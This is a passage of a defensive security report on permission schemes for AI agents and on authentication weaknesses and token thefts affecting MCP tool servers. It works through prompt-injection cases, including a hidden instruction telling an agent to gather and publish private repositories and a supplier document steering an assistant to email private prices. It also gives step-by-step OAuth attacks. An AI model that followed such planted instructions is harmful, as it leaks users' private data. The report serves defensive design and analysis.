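Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, lets an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a task. The agent has a small baseline of permanent permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within a range its owner has set. Each borrowed permission draws on a budget that slowly refills. The system shows the agent how much of the budget each permission will use, so the agent can choose a way to do the job that uses less, or give permissions back early. When the time limit expires or the budget runs out, the system withdraws the borrowed permissions whether or not the agent cooperates.

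The cost per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), with s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here w is the power of a permission, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when an agent makes many requests in a short time. φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. For example, if a rule forbids a session from combining untrusted content, private data and an outward channel, a session with one of the three has a φ of 1/3 and an s of 1.5. A session with two has a φ of 2/3 and an s of 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

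In an illustrative calculation, an agent with access to public bug reports needs to fix a failing build. Reading the public code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing it uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository opens an outward channel. If the agent reads for six minutes before asking to write, then takes six more to finish, the job uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240 units. The budget holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute.

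The same calculation includes an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private repositories and publish them. The agent borrows access to eight before the budget blocks a ninth, and eight may be enough for a harmful leak. The system prevents the leak by refusing the request to publish, because the session already contains untrusted content and private data.

Nobody has yet tested the full proposal. The October experiment tested only whether agents respond to labels showing costs. It had no budget and withdrew no permissions. Its results suggest that the labels would help somewhat, but that limiting agents' access would depend mostly on enforcement. An attacker could also stop legitimate work by making an agent waste its budget. The system can count only the permissions it issues, so if a tool server has its own key to the company's storage, the agent may have far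 more access than its budget shows.

### When the limits don't fit the request

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to tidy up the project folder. She may want it to rename a few files, or also to delete old drafts. If a program infers too few permissions from her request, the assistant will stop and ask for more access. If it infers too many, the assistant may delete something she needs, and no check will block the deletion. The FORTIS results suggest that models are most likely to choose too much power when requests are vague like this one, and a model that writes policies could make the same mistake.

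Unlike the agent, the model that writes the first policy can do so before reading any files or emails, so a hidden instruction in the folder can't influence that policy. But the request itself may contain someone else's text. Maya might paste in a supplier's email and ask the assistant to deal with it, or a program might create a request from a customer's complaint. If that text asks for the folder to be shared, a system that treats the request as authority may allow the sharing. PAuth relies on users to review each task, but people may well skim a long email they have pasted.

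Asking users more questions is a poor remedy, because people rarely rejected dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. Progent prompts users for few approvals, but someone would have to test whether they read those prompts carefully.

A person can instead write the permissions for each type of task in advance. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a reviewer specified the permitted actions and resources for every test task, and the agent could not change these permissions. This suits repeated work, such as processing invoices, but it isn't practical for every request Maya might type.

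*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing an agent's permissions when somebody assigns it a task, based on the task, the agent's role and company policy. It points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. A fixed role can also limit the damage from a bad inference about which permissions a task needs. For example, if company policy never lets a summarising assistant delete files, a vague or manipulated request cannot change that.

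### Permitted calls that cause harm together

A policy can correctly allow each call and still let data leak. Maya's assistant may reasonably need to read a supplier's document, open private price lists and email the supplier a reply. But the document could contain an instruction to include the private prices in the email. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The same combination made the attack on GitHub's MCP server possible.

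Checking a call's arguments helps only partly. A policy can require that the email go only to the supplier, but it can't easily specify what a good reply should say. Progent's Slack policy in the earlier example limits the recipient to the user but allows any message, which is harmless when only the user reads it but would be dangerous if the recipient were the person who planted the instruction.

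Elastic least privilege would apply Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows a session only two of the three ingredients. Giving up a permission wouldn't reset the count. If Maya's assistant opens the price lists and then gives up access to them, it can still copy the prices into an email. Private data would therefore count toward the limit until somebody ends the session and discards everything in it.

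This rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop Maya's reply to the supplier. To send it, she would need to approve the email herself, or have a trusted program remove sensitive material and pass the rest to a new session. A company that applied the rule to all its agents would block much ordinary office work, because a large part of that work is answering outside emails using internal documents.

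Several agents can together hold the same combination of permissions, even if none of them breaks the rule alone. For example, one may read outside emails, another may read the price lists, and a third may send messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking such permissions together before a company deploys the agents. Under elastic least privilege, sub-agents would share the record of the agent that started them, but this doesn't help if data passes to an unrelated agent.

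An agent can also cause harm by repeating a permitted action. If a payment service accepts up to €500 at a time, a misled agent could make 20 payments of €400 and lose €8,000 without breaking the limit. The service needs to count the total over a day or a task, so it must keep a reliable history across calls. Millstone and colleagues left such cumulative limits out of their evaluation. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

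## Security of deployed tool servers and stolen tokens, August 2025 to November 2026

Narrow permissions limit an attacker only if the tool server checks who is calling, and many servers on the public internet don't. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers, found through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. The team sent each address the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

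| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server without it may be harmless. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Scopes, audiences and token exchange don't protect a server like this, because an attacker doesn't need a token.

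### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the OAuth servers handled logins. They could test only about 5% of them, which they chose like this:

1. They kept the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration, because registering a client by hand at every other server would have taken too long.
2. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that required no authentication after all.
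3. They removed 573 servers that they couldn't test. Of these, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 did not really support dynamic registration.
4. They removed seven that completed the login without any action by a user.

All 119 remaining servers had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine flaw types add up to 335. The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was a registration endpoint that let anybody register a client with any return address. An attacker could register a client with a return address on the attacker's own site and send Maya a login link for it. If she consented, the server would send her authorization code to the attacker.

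The finding that every server was flawed is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers picked servers that offered dynamic registration, and the most common flaw was in dynamic registration. The other 1,310 OAuth servers advertised no registration endpoint, so they probably don't have this flaw. The researchers also excluded the 316 servers with strict access controls, which may well be better protected than the rest.

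But the selection doesn't explain all of the results. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show the return address, so a user couldn't see that the authorization code would go to a stranger. On 81 servers, the login did not properly enforce PKCE, which prevents a thief who has only the code from using it. The client sends a fingerprint of a one-time secret with the consent request and must reveal the secret to redeem the code. At least 34 servers had both flaws.

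Open registration is most dangerous when combined with another weakness. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports that the security firm Salt Labs found such combinations at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. These combinations could have exposed permissions that users had already granted.

### Flaws in the second login

Of the 119 servers, 81 (68%) connected to another service, as the document server connects to the storage API. Their users log in twice, once to the MCP server and once to the service behind it. Two of the nine flaw types concern the second login, and 18 servers had at least one of these two.

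Twelve MCP servers required PKCE from the assistant but did not use it in their own requests to the downstream service, so only the first of the two authorization codes was protected against theft.

On seven servers, an attacker could change where the code from the login ended up. Suppose the document server sends Maya's browser to the storage provider to log in. Afterwards it has to send her back to the right assistant, so it puts the assistant's return address inside `state`, a value that the provider hands back unchanged. The attack works like this:

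1. The attacker starts a login at the document server and copies the link to the provider's consent page.
2. The attacker decodes the `state` value in the link, replaces the return address and encodes it again.
3. Maya opens the link, sees the provider's genuine page and consents.
4. The provider sends her browser back to the document server, which reads the return address from `state` without checking it and sends the authorization code to the attacker.

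Zhou and colleagues confirmed this flaw on a server with tools for managing projects and migrating databases, where it let an attacker take over an account. The fix is to keep the return address on the server and put only a random reference to it in `state`. Of the 81 servers that connected onward, 40 carried an address in `state`, so most of those 40 protected it somehow.

As with the attack on a shared client ID, audience checks don't help here. Token exchange doesn't help either, because the document server would exchange the attacker's token just as it would one from Maya's assistant.

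### A second audit, with a higher figure

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit from August 2026, found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from the May study is 69.55%, which includes servers that use static keys because they also lack OAuth. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two studies found and chose their servers.

Padilla drew on eleven sources, including the same two search engines as well as code-hosting sites, package registries and directories of MCP servers, where hobby projects are common. Of the servers confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

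The audit also covered only 414 of the 640 servers that Padilla confirmed. It simulated an attacker without credentials who calls a server's tools from outside. A server that requires a login would reject most of these calls, so open servers were probably more likely to end up in the audited group. If the other 226 servers all used OAuth, the share without it would fall from 91.8% of the audited servers to 59% of all 640.

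Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, based on data from a server directory. By all these counts, a large share of public servers are open to anybody, but none of the counts is a good estimate for tool servers inside company networks, which outsiders can't scan.

Padilla counted 687 tools that ran shell commands without any access control, and 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. One let a caller make the tool server send a request to Amazon's instance metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its own credentials. This is another confused deputy problem, because the caller can't reach that address but the server can. The evidence was a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server attempted the request but doesn't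 show that any credentials came back.

### Passthrough remains uncounted

Neither study measured token passthrough, which MCP has banned since June 2025. The nine flaw types in the May study include neither forwarded tokens nor missing audience checks, and Padilla's simulated attacker had no token to present. Forwarding is also hard to detect because outside researchers cannot see the tool server's call to the downstream API. They could at least test audience checks by sending a server a token issued for a different service.

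The closest evidence is a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript SDK, which many developers use to build servers. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that HTTP servers built with the affected versions accepted tokens issued for another service. The project disclosed this in October 2026, sixteen months after the protocol made audience checks compulsory. Developers have to install the new version and also set an option to fix the flaw. Nobody has published a count of the affected servers.

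Frequent rule changes may be part of the explanation. Dhamsania (2026) suggests in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. Zhou and colleagues think many developers implemented just enough of the login to make it work and left out the security checks.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The server measurements identify weaknesses but don't cover how attackers use them. One of the largest thefts of OAuth tokens, which did not involve MCP, was from Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owned Drift. To record sales leads and look up customers, Drift needed access to each business's Salesforce account, where the business kept its customer records. Drift therefore stored OAuth tokens for all of these businesses, much as a document server might store a refresh token for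 every employee.

Google's threat intelligence group reported in August 2025 that attackers had used these tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

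The tokens gave the attackers access to customer accounts, sales records and support cases. The attackers then searched the text they had exported for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, because people often paste these into support requests. A stolen Salesforce token could therefore expose systems that had no connection to Drift. A few businesses had also connected Drift to their email, and the attackers used the tokens for that connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

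On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

### The official Python SDK, September 2026

In the Drift case, the attackers broke into the company that held the tokens. A flaw in MCP's official Python SDK let an attacker get credentials without a break-in if someone connected an assistant to the attacker's server. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the maintainers' advisory and a test by Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw.

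Suppose a developer builds Maya's assistant with this kit and gives it a client identifier and secret for the company's authorization server. If Maya connects it to a malicious MCP server, the attack goes like this:

1. The assistant's client asks the malicious server where to log in.
2. The server either names an authorization server that the attacker controls, or supplies login details that name the company's real one but direct credentials to the attacker.
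3. The client opens the company's genuine login page, and Maya consents. A client that runs without a user skips this step.
4. The client sends its secret to the attacker, along with the authorization code and the PKCE secret if there was a login.
5. The attacker presents these to the real authorization server and receives a valid access token.

PKCE normally makes a stolen code useless, but here the client also exposes the one-time secret. Cycode completed the exchange in a test and obtained a token with every permission granted to the application. The severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for clients that run without a user and 6.5 for those that need someone to log in.

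Two checks on the authorization server's identity counter different versions of the attack. First, login details fetched from an address should name that address as the issuer, which exposes a server pretending to be the company's. Model Context Protocol notes that an MCP proposal only restated this rule, which an older OAuth standard already required. Second, the authorization server can include its name in the reply it sends through the browser, and the client can compare that name with the one it expected. Duende Software (2026) explains that this defends against "mix-up" attacks, in which a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them.

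A client that runs without a user gets no reply through the browser. If a malicious server openly names the attacker's own authorization server, the client can detect the problem only if it knows which authorization server its secret is for. The maintainers fixed the kit in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but for the two current login methods that work without a user, the upgrade has no effect until the developer also sets `issuer=` to the right authorization server. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

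The stolen secret works until somebody changes it, so upgrading doesn't lock out an attacker who already has it. The Hacker News advises developers whose clients may have connected to an untrusted server to replace the secret and revoke the tokens.

### Mittwald, October and November 2026

Mittwald, a German web host used mainly by web agencies, offered customers an MCP server so that their AI assistants could manage their hosting. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the company's account of an attack on the server. The attacker first tested a flaw in it on 21 October, behaved like an ordinary customer for several days, and exploited the flaw on 27 October. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off. It counted 56 compromised customer projects.

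The attacker read session tokens from the server. A website gives a browser or program a session token after a successful login, so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. The token normally carries all of the user's rights and has no list of scopes. Each stolen token gave the attacker the customer's rights in mStudio, Mittwald's control panel, over every project the customer could access. Passwords and two-factor authentication gave no protection, because the customer had already passed those checks.

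As in the Drift case, the damage could spread through stored credentials. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that the company advised customers to replace any credentials stored in the projects, such as those for databases, email accounts and outside APIs, and to look for SSH accounts they did not create. SSH lets users log in to a server and run commands, so an attacker who has added an SSH account can return after the session token stops working.

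Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it isn't known whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an MCP library. By 13 November the company had not published the detailed report it had promised. It also hadn't explained how the MCP server came to hold session tokens, so outsiders can't tell whether this was token passthrough. A second attack on 12 November came through a flaw in the company's website, and Mittwald said it had found no access to internal systems.

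### Which defences would have limited the damage

| Defence | Drift | Python SDK | Mittwald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scopes | Yes | Yes, if the authorization server enforces them | Yes |
| Audience checks | No | Only when a user logs in | Unclear |
| Shorter lifetimes | Only for refresh tokens | Very little | Partly |
| Token exchange | No | No | Partly, at best |

Narrower scopes would have helped in all three cases. A chat agent that records leads doesn't need to export years of support cases, and without them the attackers would have found fewer passwords and keys. At Mittwald, an agency that wanted help with one website could have given its assistant access to that project alone, if the MCP server had offered that option. KIberblick advises customers of other hosts to check whether they can limit a token to single projects or to read-only access. But an assistant that manages a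 website has to be able to change it, so even the narrowest useful token would have let the attacker damage that site.

With the Python flaw, the authorization server has to limit which scopes the client can get. An attacker who has the client's secret can write a new token request and ask for any scope, so having the client request only `files:read` doesn't help. Narrow scopes reduce what each stolen token can do, but they would not have reduced the number of businesses whose tokens Drift held.

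Audience checks would have made no difference to the Salesforce thefts, because the attackers presented Salesforce tokens to Salesforce. Such checks can stop an attack through the Python flaw only if a user is present. When Maya logs in at the genuine page, the client should name the malicious MCP server as the `resource`, and an authorization server that enforces this parameter would refuse the request. Without a user, the client sends its secret straight to the attacker, who can then use it to request a token for any permitted resource.

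At Mittwald, separate tokens might have helped if the flaw exposed only the tokens that assistants sent in, because tokens with the MCP server as their audience would not have given direct access to mStudio. But if the attacker could read everything the server held, the tokens for mStudio would have been exposed too.

A short lifetime on access tokens would have done little for Drift's customers, because a refresh token can be used to get new access tokens. Refresh tokens that expire after a few weeks without use would have protected businesses that had tried Drift and forgotten about it, but not active customers. In the Python case, the most valuable thing to steal is the client secret, which doesn't expire. A client that proves its identity with a private key is safer, because it sends a signed statement that soon expires instead of the key itself.

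Shorter sessions at Mittwald would have protected customers who used the MCP server only once or twice. But for eight days, the attacker could have read regular users' fresh tokens as they arrived. An attacker also needs only a few minutes in the control panel to add an SSH account.

Token exchange could not easily have replaced Drift's stored tokens. Drift worked in the background, talking with website visitors, and often no employee was logged in whose token it could exchange. Salesforce would also have had to accept grants from hundreds of companies' identity providers. Token exchange would not have stopped the Python attack either, which happens while the client is getting its first token. Exchange could increase the harm if the client is itself a tool server allowed to exchange tokens. A thief with that server's secret could then exchange any employee token they had also stolen, within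 the limits of the server's exchange policy.

The case for exchange is somewhat better for Mittwald. If the MCP server had traded each incoming token for a one-minute token limited to one project, the stolen credentials would have been less useful, mostly because of the project limit. Exchange improves most on stored tokens when a server keeps credentials for people who no longer use it. But Mittwald told customers to assume a compromise if they had used the server after 27 October, which suggests that the attacker mostly got tokens from people who used it during the break-in. Those people would have been exposed even with exchange, because their assistants were sending tokens to a server that the attacker could read.

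Okta, the login company, reported that the Drift attackers tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This much older control works well for a service like Drift, which calls from a small and stable set of servers, but it would be much harder to apply to a desktop assistant that Maya uses at home, at the office and on trains.
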